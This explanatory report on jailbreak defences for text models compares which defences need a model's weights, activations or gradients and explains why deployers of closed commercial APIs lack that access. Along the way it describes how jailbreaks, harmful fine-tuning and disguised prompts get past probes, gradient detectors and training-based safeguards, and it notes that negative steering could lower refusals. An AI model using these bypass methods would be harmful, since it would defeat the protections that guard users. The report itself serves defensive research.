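# Why jailbreak defences that need a model's weights or architecture cannot be used on closed commercial generative systems

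## What a closed generative system is and what its customers can reach

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or video in response to a request, usually a written one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large text models and sell access to them over the internet. A customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns the result, so the customer never receives the model itself. A closed system is a generative model that its owner offers only as a service of this kind, without disclosing its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its architecture (the arrangement of its parts).

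The companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 and catalogued 63 defences and 116 attacks. Many defences need access to the inside of the model, which a business that rents a closed model does not have. How far this rules those defences out, and what the business can use instead, depends first on what "the inside" contains.

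### What happens inside a model

A text model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The weights are the numbers the layers use to multiply and add. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one request to the next, while the model computes new activations for every prompt.

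The last step turns logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. APIs that report token probabilities give their natural logarithms, or log-probabilities: about −0.22 for a token with probability 0.8, about −4.6 for one with probability 0.01.

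Some APIs also let the customer change how the next token is sampled. A logit bias adds a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Adding 2 multiplies that token's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, so a token with a 20% chance rises to about 65%. Temperature divides all logits by a constant, and low values make the model pick the most likely token almost every time. The `top_p` setting discards unlikely tokens.

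A gradient measures how much a score would change if a number that feeds into it changed slightly. The score might be the probability of a refusal, and the number might be a weight or part of the prompt's numerical representation. Computing a gradient means working backwards through every layer, which requires the weights and the stored activations. Developers train models with gradients, and some defences use them to recognise attacks.

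Image and video models also have weights, activations and gradients, though many refine a noisy picture over a series of steps instead of choosing tokens one at a time.

### Jailbreaks and the places to stop them

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a harmful goal G and looks for the prompt P that maximises

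Pr[ JUDGE(R, G) = True ]

where R is the model's response to P and JUDGE is a classifier that decides whether R fulfils the goal. The probability is there because the model draws its tokens at random, so that the same prompt can fail once and succeed on the next try. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate.

A guardrail adds a check that returns either "allow" or "block". The attacker then has to get both an "allow" from the guardrail and a harmful response from the model. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, a defence can act in three places: the prompt, the response, or some internal feature of the model.

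An input filter examines the prompt before the model runs, which saves computation when it blocks a prompt. An output filter can examine the response, but it has to wait for the model to generate text. A defence can also act on the model between these two points, by reading its activations as it generates, adding something to them, or changing how it picks tokens. Retraining also belongs in this group. Wang and colleagues exclude it from their definition of a guardrail because a guardrail does not change the weights, but like the other methods in the group, it requires the customer to have access to the model itself.

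### Who holds what

The provider is the company that holds a model's weights and runs it. The deployer is the business or developer that builds a product on the model through the API, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. Deployers can also get access to some models through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. This changes little for the deployer, which still sends requests and receives responses.

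*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) reports that deployers usually work with a model whose weights they don't change. Some product teams get the model as a managed service. Others could in principle change the weights, but internal rules or a lack of infrastructure stop them. Both add a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every user's message) and content filters. Abdulkadir's experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, but did not change them.

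That experiment shows why "closed" and "black-box" need separate definitions. "Closed" describes how an owner distributes a model, while "black-box" means that a particular party can only send inputs and read outputs. A closed model is black-box to its customers but white-box to its provider, whose engineers can inspect and change everything. An open-weight model is black-box to a deployer that rents it through somebody else's API, until the deployer downloads a copy.

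Grey-box access falls between the two extremes and gives the customer a few extra signals, such as token probabilities. Papers draw the lines between access levels differently. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) counts logits, gradients and reasoning traces as white-box signals, and Mia and colleagues likewise define a black-box attacker as one without access to parameters, gradients, logits or hidden representations. A separate grey-box level is useful for commercial APIs because some providers have sold token probabilities while withholding everything deeper in the model.

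Besides these levels, we can distinguish read access, which lets a party observe a model's internal quantities, from write access, which lets it change the weights or the computation. A deployer might have limited access of one kind and none of the other. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, needs read access. Retraining needs write access, and so does a steering vector, a direction added to the activations during generation to change the model's behaviour.

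### The argument for working from outside

The case that deployers of closed systems need external filters has four premises:

1. Some defences compute on a model's internals or change them.
2. The deployer's interface permits neither.
3. Nothing that the deployer can obtain from another model makes up for this.
4. The provider's own protection does not meet every deployer's need.

Therefore the deployer needs a filter that works from outside the model.

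Each premise could be false on its own. If a detector built on a freely available model worked just as well on the closed one, the deployer could get the benefits of internal access without having it. If the provider already blocked everything the deployer wanted blocked, the deployer would have nothing to add. Apart from its users' safety, the deployer has its own reason to want misuse blocked, because Anthropic can take action against a deployer's whole organisation when its customers misuse Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company launched a way for platforms to identify their end customers only in October 2026, which allows it to ban a single customer.

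Deployers can also get around this conclusion in two ways. The first is to run an open-weight model on their own machines, which gives them full read and write access but requires hardware and staff and may reduce quality. The argument therefore applies only to deployers that have decided, for commercial or technical reasons, to stay with a closed model. The second is to rely on the system prompt, which also works from outside the model. This looks weak, since a jailbroken model has by definition stopped following such instructions. In Abdulkadir's experiment, four safety reminders in the system prompt reduced jailbreak success from 98% to 96%, a difference of one prompt in 50.

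A filter may be needed and still not work well. In the same experiment, an output filter alone reduced jailbreak success only to 90%. The model was old and small, and the same classifier both filtered outputs and judged success, so the figures provide little evidence about current products. They are still a reason not to treat the conclusion as a recommendation of just any commercial filter.

### What the interfaces expose

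The premise about the interface is the easiest to check, because providers publish what their APIs accept and return. The table below shows this for three models as of late November 2026: GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model; GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of that generation; and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The OpenAI entries draw on *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, and the model page *GPT-6 Astra*. The Claude entries draw mainly on Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which lists field by field how the Claude API treats a request in OpenAI's format.

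| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Text | Text | Text |
| System prompt | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Token log-probabilities | Unavailable | Only with reasoning off | Request ignored, field always empty |
| Logit bias | Not covered in the GPT-6 guide | Not covered in the GPT-6 guide | Ignored |
| Temperature, `top_p` | Unavailable | Only with reasoning off | Error for any non-default value |
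| Fine-tuning | Not supported | No new self-serve jobs after 6 January 2027 | Not among the API's request fields |
| Reasoning text | No raw trace documented | No raw trace documented | A summary at most |
| Provider's safety checks | OpenAI monitors for misalignment | No separate entry in the guide | Classifiers can end a reply; the API returns a category and an explanation |
| Activations, gradients, weights | No such field | No such field | No such field |

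The Claude column needs a caveat because Anthropic's list describes a compatibility layer, meant for trying Claude with software written for OpenAI, and some features work only in Anthropic's native API. Anthropic directs developers to the native version of such features, including prompt caching and strict schemas for tools. It does not do this for log-probabilities or logit bias, which suggests that the native API lacks them too.

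At OpenAI, access to token probabilities now depends on reasoning, the intermediate text that newer models generate before they answer. OpenAI instructs developers to remove the log-probability parameters, along with temperature and `top_p`, from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can be turned off on GPT-6 Sol but not on its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, or on GPT-6 Astra, so a deployer that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol loses access to log-probabilities. Where log-probabilities are still available, they cover only the output tokens. They show how likely the model was to generate each token, and nobody can use them to recover the activations or gradients that many defences need.

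Anthropic has been removing a different set of controls. Its 2025 documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, listed `top_p` as fully supported and accepted any temperature between 0 and 1, but log-probabilities and logit bias were already on the list of ignored fields. From Claude 4.7 onwards, a temperature below 1 returns an error. In August 2026 Anthropic removed temperature, `top_p` and a related setting from the message functions of its Python library. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also reject "prefill", where the deployer writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. Prefill gave deployers crude control over generation without access to the weights.

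Customers have also lost access to the full text of a model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a different model, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (2025). On Claude Opus 5, the text field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The customer's software also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which it passes back in later turns but cannot read. Anthropic states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". A prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning verbatim can be refused under a dedicated category, `reasoning_extraction`. This rules out defences that monitor a model's reasoning, unless they can work from a summary.

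Evidence on whether Google's Gemini returns log-probabilities is limited. A reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, states that Gemini does not yet return them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not establish whether Google's native interface does. Support can also differ between models from the same company, and OpenAI warns developers that this is true of its own models, particularly newer reasoning models.

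Fine-tuning is the main way a deployer can change a closed model's weights. The deployer supplies training examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the deployer calls that copy through the API. The weights never leave the provider, and the deployer can use only the training methods the provider supports, so a defence whose training requires access to activations cannot be applied this way. OpenAI is phasing out this option. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, in July it excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new job. Tessl, a software vendor, reported after the May announcement that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's, but did not specify which versions.

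Image and video services are harder to compare in this way. OpenAI sells its image models as separate products, which return a finished picture. The data a defence might need, such as the numerical encoding of the prompt or the half-finished images, exists only on the provider's machines during generation and is not in the returned file. For these services, the premise rests more on this reasoning than on a comparison of documented features, and individual services may offer safety settings that weaken it.

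Customers have no access to the weights, activations or gradients of the leading text models, but some have other kinds of access. Deployers can still get token probabilities from OpenAI if they use a smaller model and do without reasoning, and some enterprise customers can still fine-tune models. In 2025 Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. The limits are commercial policy, so a large enough customer may be able to negotiate. But the public interfaces have been offering less access over time, and a defence that relies on one of the remaining signals could lose it with the next model.

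In August 2026 Anthropic introduced "inference hooks" for organisations that use its Claude applications, and in October it took them out of beta. The organisation names its own security server, and Claude holds each covered prompt until that server returns "allow" or "deny". The provider's own product thus officially supports an external filter, but the filter rules on the prompt and the hook gives no access to the model's internals.

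### Why providers withhold the rest

The reason Anthropic gives most prominently is copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses the Chinese company MiniMax of doing this to Claude on a large scale. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Because it is difficult to distinguish ordinary customers from those who reach the API through resellers and networks of fraudulent accounts, the provider has a motive to limit what every customer receives.

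Anthropic links some of its restrictions on reasoning text to distillation. Its API now checks that a customer returns a block of encrypted reasoning with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, because Anthropic says that changing this context is a known technique for "industrial-scale illicit distillation". Amazon, which resells the models, gives a vaguer reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking* says that summaries offer the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse".

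These statements concern reasoning text, and extending them to token probabilities and activations is a small inference. Someone copying a model learns more from the full distribution over possible next tokens than from the single token sampled, and would learn still more from activations. Internals also help attackers, since some of the jailbreak methods that Wang and colleagues survey use gradients to refine a prompt, and a provider that served gradients to defenders would be serving them to everyone with an account. The removal of temperature and `top_p` is harder to explain, because these settings reveal little. Anthropic mentions that text from requests with non-default values might lack its watermark on some models, which may be part of the motive.

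Even if all of these reasons are sound, they do not help a deployer. They explain why providers are unlikely to open up the interface, and they apply most strongly to the newest and most capable models.

### A model that changes under its customer

The provider of a rented model also decides which version runs. Providers give customers some control through snapshots, which are fixed versions under dated names. For GPT-5, a deployer could request `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and keep getting that version. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a single snapshot, `gpt-6-astra`, with no date in its name. If OpenAI updated the model behind that name, the deployer would have no documented way to stay on the earlier version.

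Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for image models and specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the notice. The image model `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21` is due to shut down on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after the date in its name. When a model is retired, any models fine-tuned from it are retired too. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November, which gave customers two months' notice. Terms can also vary with the seller. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* rules out retiring the model from Amazon's platform before 8 September 2027.

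A successor model can differ in ways that matter to a defence even if it answers ordinary questions similarly. Claude Haiku 5.5 splits text into tokens differently from Haiku 4.5, so anything that counts or matches tokens needs revision. More important, protection measured on one model may not hold on the next. Mia and colleagues tested the same defences on two open-weight models and found that how well the defences worked depended heavily on the model and the attack.

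The provider also changes the systems around the model on its own schedule. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers, introduced with the Claude 4 models, that can cut off a reply partway. When a classifier intervenes, the deployer's software receives a notice with a category and an explanation. A separate model writes the reasoning summaries, and AWS notes that the prompt for that model "is subject to change". If a deployer builds a monitor on those summaries, the monitor's input could change even when the deployer's code and the main model stay the same.

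## Defences for text models and the access each one needs

A deployer can run a defence only if they can get the numbers it takes as input. Researchers have developed most defences for text models on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, where all these numbers are available.

### Probes on activations

Harmful and harmless prompts tend to produce different activations, and the difference often persists when an attacker disguises a harmful request well enough that the model answers it. A probe turns this difference into a score. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression:

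score = sigmoid(w · h + b), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, often for the last token of the prompt, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To train the probe, developers run labelled prompts through the model, record h for each one, and fit w and b so that harmful prompts score close to 1 and harmless prompts close to 0. At run time, the software copies h as the model processes a prompt and lets the request through only if the score is below a threshold.

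Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.6) and b = −1.2. Then

w · h + b = 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.4

and sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5 the software would block this prompt, and with a threshold of 0.7 it would let it through.

A deployer can choose w, b and the threshold, but h exists only on the provider's machines, and the API does not return it. Some providers sell embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, but a separate model computes them. If a classifier is trained on these embeddings, its input contains information about the prompt but not about how the protected model processed it.

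With full access, probes can work very well. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an elaborate one called AbnorDetector. It averages each layer's activations over normal prompts and over attacks, and keeps the layers where the two averages differ most in direction. A small neural network then classifies each new prompt from its last token's activations in those layers. Accuracy on jailbreaks averaged 97.43% across four open-weight models (Llama-2-7b-chat, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Gemma-7b-it).

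That figure would probably be lower against new attacks, because the training data included examples of the same four kinds of attack used in the test. A lighter version of the detector, which only counts how many neurons are strongly active, caught as few as 76% of one kind of attack on the smaller Llama 3.1 model. Its threshold for "strongly active" also had to be tuned for each model, which requires access to the activations. The threshold was 0.2 on Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.05 on the largest model.

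In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tested whether the difference in activations appears across a wider range of models. Their eight models included base models with no safety training and Mamba, which does not use the transformer design of most text models. For each layer, they stacked the activations of all N prompts, with T tokens per prompt and d numbers per token, into an N × T × d block. They then used tensor decomposition to approximate the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns, so that 20 numbers, z, described each prompt. The final classifier used the same formula as above, with z in place of h.

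Jailbreaks and harmless prompts separated well in all eight models, often from the early layers on. The approach therefore doesn't depend on one architecture, and only a lack of access prevents a deployer from using it on a closed model. Providers have that access to their own models, and some run probes on them. However, the prompts were mostly role-play and other instructions in ordinary language, and Kadali and Papalexakis did not test attacks that an algorithm optimises against the model.

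### Detectors that compute gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients, which can carry information that is hard to find in activations. It computes how the model's weights would have to change for the model to agree to a given prompt. Agreeing to a harmful prompt conflicts with the model's safety training, and the required changes look similar across harmful prompts.

To prepare GradSafe, Xie and colleagues paired each of two harmful and two harmless prompts with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how unlikely the model is to give that reply) with respect to its weights. They split these gradients into rows and columns, which gave about 2.5 million slices for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They kept only the slices in which the harmful prompts' gradients resembled each other and differed clearly from those of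 the harmless prompts. With their settings, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns remained.

At run time the software pairs the incoming prompt x with "Sure", computes the gradient g_j(x) for each retained slice j, and compares it with the stored average r_j from the harmful examples:

score(x) = average over j of cos(g_j(x), r_j)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. GradSafe flags a prompt whose score is above 0.25. Each check requires a backward pass through the model, so GradSafe needs access to the weights as well as the activations, although it changes neither.

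On Llama-2-7b-chat, GradSafe reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.755 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and 0.936 on XSTest, a set of 450 short test prompts. This measure summarises how well a detector balances missed attacks against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Llama Guard, a guard model Meta trained on about 10,000 examples, scored 0.635 and 0.889. When Xie and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 without safety training, GradSafe's score on XSTest fell to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random guessing. The method therefore depends on how the provider trained the model.

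Xie and colleagues could not run GradSafe on GPT-4 because they had no access to its gradients. They could only send it each prompt through the API and ask for a one-word safety verdict. They compared these verdicts with GradSafe running on a smaller model, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 did slightly better on XSTest's short, clear prompts (0.921 against 0.900) and worse on ToxicChat's messy real ones (0.604 against 0.707).

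GradSafe misses some later attacks. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on four sets of attacks in 2025, it caught 98% and 91% of two sets, 41% of the third and none of the 100 attacks in the fourth. The comparison with AbnorDetector favoured AbnorDetector, which had trained on examples of all four, but GradSafe's failure on the fourth set does not depend on that comparison.

### Gradient Cuff and the part of it that needs no internals

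Although its name suggests otherwise, Gradient Cuff does not compute true gradients. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt x as the probability that the model does not refuse it:

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of a refusal. Nobody can look p(x) up directly, so the software sends the prompt N times and searches each reply for typical refusal phrases. If Y_i is 1 when reply i contains such a phrase and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

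f(x) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ_i Y_i

The first step of the method blocks the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5. With N = 10 and seven refusals, f(x) is 0.3, so this step blocks the prompt. With two refusals, f(x) is 0.8, and the prompt goes on to the second step.

The second step measures how sharply f changes when the prompt changes slightly. Before a model processes text, it converts each token into a vector from a stored table. Gradient Cuff adds the same small random vector u_i to all of these token vectors, estimates f again, and repeats this P times. With e(x) for the original token vectors and μ for the size of the change, the estimated slope is

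g(x) = Σ_i [f(e(x) + μu_i) − f(e(x))] / μ · u_i

The software blocks the prompt if the length of g(x) is above a threshold. Hu and colleagues found that f tends to change more abruptly around jailbreaks than around harmless prompts. They used a collection of harmless prompts to set the threshold so that the filter would wrongly refuse no more than a chosen share of them, usually 5%.

The first step could run on a closed model because it uses only the model's replies, but the second could not, since an API accepts text and converts it into vectors itself. Hu and colleagues say the whole method can be used on closed models only if the developer deploys it.

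In tests against six kinds of jailbreak on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the first step alone, which is the part a deployer can run, stopped 69.8% of attempts and wrongly refused 1.2% of harmless queries. Both steps together stopped 88.3% of attempts and wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless queries. On Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model with weaker safety training, the first step stopped only 29.6% of attempts, and both together stopped 74.3%. The first step is therefore much weaker on a model that rarely refuses, which is where a deployer would need it most.

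The full method with N = P = 10 also needs up to 110 generations per prompt. The first step alone needs ten, although the software could cut each reply short after the opening words. Hu and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.6, which a customer of GPT-6 Astra cannot do, so the 0.5 cut-off would need to be retested on that model.

A deployer might try to imitate the second step by altering the prompt's text instead of its vectors. SmoothLLM, another defence in the same tests, takes a similar approach, making several altered copies of a prompt and combining the replies. It stopped 41.3% of the jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, and the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark was 30.3% with SmoothLLM, compared with 46.2% with Gradient Cuff. Changing letters or words can damage a prompt's meaning, whereas a small shift in the token vectors mostly preserves it.

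Gradient Cuff has limits even with full access to the model. When Hu and colleagues adapted one of the attacks to the defence, the share of attempts that Gradient Cuff stopped on Vicuna-7B fell from 69.4% to 35.6%.

### Steering and other changes to the computation

The activations that let a probe recognise a harmful prompt can also be a place to intervene. Developers run a set of harmful prompts that the model refuses and a set of harmless ones through the model and take the difference between the average activations:

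v = mean(h for harmful prompts) − mean(h for harmless prompts)

Adding this steering vector during generation makes a refusal more likely:

h′ = h + αv

The constant α sets the strength of the steering. With the h from the earlier example, v = (0.5, −0.1, 0.2) and α = 2, the layer passes on (1.8, −0.4, 1.9) instead of (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), and all later layers work from the changed vector. Steering on every prompt would make the model start refusing harmless requests too, so a careful system first applies a probe and steers only when the score is high.

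Steering doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs read access to the model's activations to find the steering vector v, and write access to them every time the model runs. Providers have a clear reason not to sell that write access, because a customer could use a negative coefficient α to make the model less likely to refuse.

Kadali and Papalexakis tried skipping parts of the model instead. Their software scored each layer with its own probe and bypassed any layer that scored above 0.7, passing its input on unchanged. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, so that the model's own refusals would not inflate the result. The bypass stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. Bypassing only the attention components, which pass information between tokens, stopped 61 jailbreaks.

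In this count, garbled or truncated text was a successful defence if it was harmless. A commercial product would need to replace such text with a proper refusal. The test prompts came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, although Kadali and Papalexakis kept the two sets separate. Most of the 22 attacks that got through used a persona or role-play and repeated their instructions throughout the prompt.

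Defences of this kind can fail when the model changes. RobustKV, for example, deletes the parts of a prompt that get little of the model's attention from its working memory, on the assumption that these include the harmful request hidden in a jailbreak. In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) tested RobustKV on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat before and after an attacker fine-tuned the model on data that included harmful examples. Attacks succeeded 0.7% to 5.2% of the time before fine-tuning, depending on the attack, and 31.7% to 64.5% of the time after it. Fine-tuning had changed what the model attended to, so the assumption no longer held.

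### Control over the choice of words

SafeDecoding acts at the last stage, after the model has computed its probabilities and before the software picks a token. Developers first fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This copy, the "expert", runs alongside the original. For each of the first few tokens of a reply, the software considers candidates that both models rank highly and combines the two probabilities:

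p′(t) = p(t) + α · (q(t) − p(t))

where p(t) is the original model's probability for token t and q(t) is the expert's. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 60%, "Sorry" 20% and a third token 20%, while the expert gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. With α = 1.5, "Sure" falls to 15%, "Sorry" rises to 80%, and the third token falls to 5%. The original model then writes the rest of the reply as usual, and a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

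In tests by Hu and colleagues, SafeDecoding stopped 95.5% of jailbreaks on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 88.0% on Vicuna-7B, more than Gradient Cuff. But it refused 8% of harmless queries on LLaMA and 28% on Vicuna, which would make it unusable for most products built on a model like Vicuna.

To run SafeDecoding, a deployer would need to get both models' probabilities at each step and choose the next token. Some APIs come close to allowing this. On GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, a deployer can request a single token with its log-probability and, where the API lists them, those of the most likely alternatives. An organisation that can still fine-tune a copy could use it as the expert, provided that the copy also returns log-probabilities. The deployer's software would combine the numbers, choose a token and ask the original model to continue from there. Continuing this way requires an API that accepts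 the opening words of a reply, and some models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, can reject them.

A simpler version avoids this problem by using only the first token. If the combined probabilities favour an apology, the deployer's software can return a standard refusal itself. The defence is then a filter based on token probabilities and no longer controls the model's decoding. It would also stop working if the deployer moved to GPT-6 Astra, which does not return token probabilities.

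Logit bias is a weaker defence because it applies equally to every prompt. Suppose that "Sorry" has a 20% chance of opening the reply to a jailbreak and a 1% chance for a harmless question. Adding 5 to its logit raises the chance to about 97% for the jailbreak, but also to about 60% for the harmless question. A deployer could apply the bias only to suspicious prompts, but would need another filter to find them, and that filter could block them without the bias.

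### Changes to the weights

The defences so far leave the model's weights alone at run time. A provider can instead train the model to resist attacks, and the deployer then needs no extra software. The classic method is adversarial training. For each harmful request x, an algorithm searches a set A(x) of disguised versions for the one that works best, and training then makes the model more likely to refuse it:

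minimise over θ: average over x of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(refusal | x′; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, and L is low when the model is likely to refuse. The model learns to resist the disguises that the search finds, but attackers can invent others.

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this by attacking the activations instead of the text. It adds a disturbance δ of limited size to the activations at some layer, chooses the δ that makes a harmful answer most likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

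minimise over θ: average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(refusal | h(x) + δ; θ) ]

One round of training is meant to cover even disguises that nobody has written yet, on the assumption that many different disguises cause similar disturbances inside the model. Finding δ requires gradients with respect to activations, and the training requires write access to both activations and weights.

Circuit breakers also train on activations, but they don't teach the model to refuse. Developers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train the new version with two losses, one for harmful text and one for ordinary text:

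L_harmful = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

L_ordinary = ‖h_old − h_new‖

The first loss pushes the new activations for harmful text towards a right angle with the old ones, so the model loses the internal state that would have produced the harmful answer. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, which protects the model's usefulness. A model with circuit breakers may produce nonsense when a jailbreak works, because its training disrupted the harmful process without teaching the model to refuse instead.

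Defences that train on a model's internals can still fail against new disguises. Jiang and Pan tested three methods for making a model resist later harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material, Vaccine trains the model to tolerate disturbances in its representations, and Booster limits how quickly the model can learn harmful behaviour. After an attacker had fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, plainly worded harmful requests succeeded 36.3% of the time against RepNoise, 25.7% against Vaccine and 3.5% against Booster. When the attacker used a disguise that had not appeared in the defensive training, the rates rose to 75.2%, 71.0% and 63.6%.

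The attacker in this experiment could retrain the model, which end users of a commercial product can't do. The figures therefore don't measure how well circuit breakers or latent adversarial training would perform against attacks that use only prompts.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A fine-tuning API gives a deployer narrow, indirect write access to a closed model's weights. The deployer could use it for a basic form of adversarial training by uploading disguised requests paired with refusals. The deployer cannot use it for circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, because both train on activations.

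MetaDefense, the method that Jiang and Pan propose, fits through this narrow opening because it expresses the whole defence as text. They train the model to answer a short question appended to each request, asking whether it is harmful or harmless. A second question asks the same about a partly written reply. At run time the software compares the probabilities of the words "harmful" and "harmless" and refuses if "harmful" is more likely. Otherwise the model writes some tokens and the software checks again. The number of tokens before the next check is

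k = γ · p(harmless)

With γ = 32 and a probability of 0.5, the next check comes after 16 tokens. A more confident verdict delays the next check, up to a maximum of 32 tokens.

Most of the tests used open-weight models, but Jiang and Pan also tried MetaDefense on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. As the attacker, they fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, with disguised harmful examples as 10% of the training data. This raised the attack success rate from 15.0% to 54.0%. When they acted as the defender and trained the model with MetaDefense first, the rate after fine-tuning on the same attack data was 1.5%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.0% with and without the defence.

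Both rounds of training and the check on the incoming request went through OpenAI's API. To check the reply, the software examined it every 16 tokens instead of using the formula above, and stopped generation if it found harm. Jiang and Pan do not specify whether these checks compared the probabilities of the two words or used the word the model returned. This matters for newer models, because a customer who gets no log-probabilities could only use the returned word.

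The defence depended on the training. In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, Jiang and Pan asked the two questions without training the model to answer them, and between 56.9% and 71.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with between 0.2% and 6.4% with training. So the experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a customer can never use a defence that changes a closed model's weights.

However, the experiment covered only one old model, one task and one kind of disguise, and its attacker was a customer who could fine-tune the model. Deployers mainly worry about end users who can only write prompts. The experiment did not include the comparison that matters for those users, which is between the original GPT-3.5 and the same model with MetaDefense alone. Jiang and Pan describe the method as compatible with closed models when the provider deploys it.

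Several practical problems would remain. A provider that screens uploads might reject the training data, because it includes harmful requests with harmful answers. A deployer would also have to send the text again for each check, about 20 times for a reply of 320 tokens, whereas a provider can reuse its earlier computation. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much a deployer would gain from changing the weights. In the same paper, Jiang and Pan trained a separate language model to classify requests as harmful or harmless. On LLaMA-2-7B, this classifier kept the attack success rate below 1% for plainly worded requests and for all three disguises, compared with 1.0% to 7.2% for MetaDefense. Its main disadvantage was that it doubled the memory requirement, from 26.3 to 52.6 gigabytes. That disadvantage mostly disappears for a deployer of a closed model, who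 doesn't pay directly for the main model's memory. The classifier also needs no access to the model it protects.

### Access needs compared

The table below lists what each method must be able to read and change in the protected model. "Training" means training that model or a copy of it, not a small separate classifier.

| Defence | Read access | Write access | Gradients | Training | Could it run on a current API? |
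|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Activations | None | No | No | No |
| GradSafe | Weights and activations | None | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient Cuff, first step | Replies only | None | No | No | Yes, with about ten generations per prompt |
| Gradient Cuff, second step | Token vectors | Token vectors | Estimated from replies | No | No |
| Steering | Activations | Activations during generation | No | No | No |
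| Layer bypass | Activations | Order of computation | No | No | No |
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities at each step | Choice of token | Only to train the expert | A copy | Only a rough imitation, on models that return log-probabilities |
| Adversarial training on text | Replies, or gradients for a stronger search | Weights | Yes, on the provider's side | Yes | A basic form, where fine-tuning is still open |
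| Latent adversarial training | Activations | Activations and weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Circuit breakers | Activations of old and new versions | Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| MetaDefense | Probabilities of two words, or possibly the reply | Weights | Yes, on the provider's side | Yes | Partly, where fine-tuning is still open |

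## Image and video defences tied to one architecture

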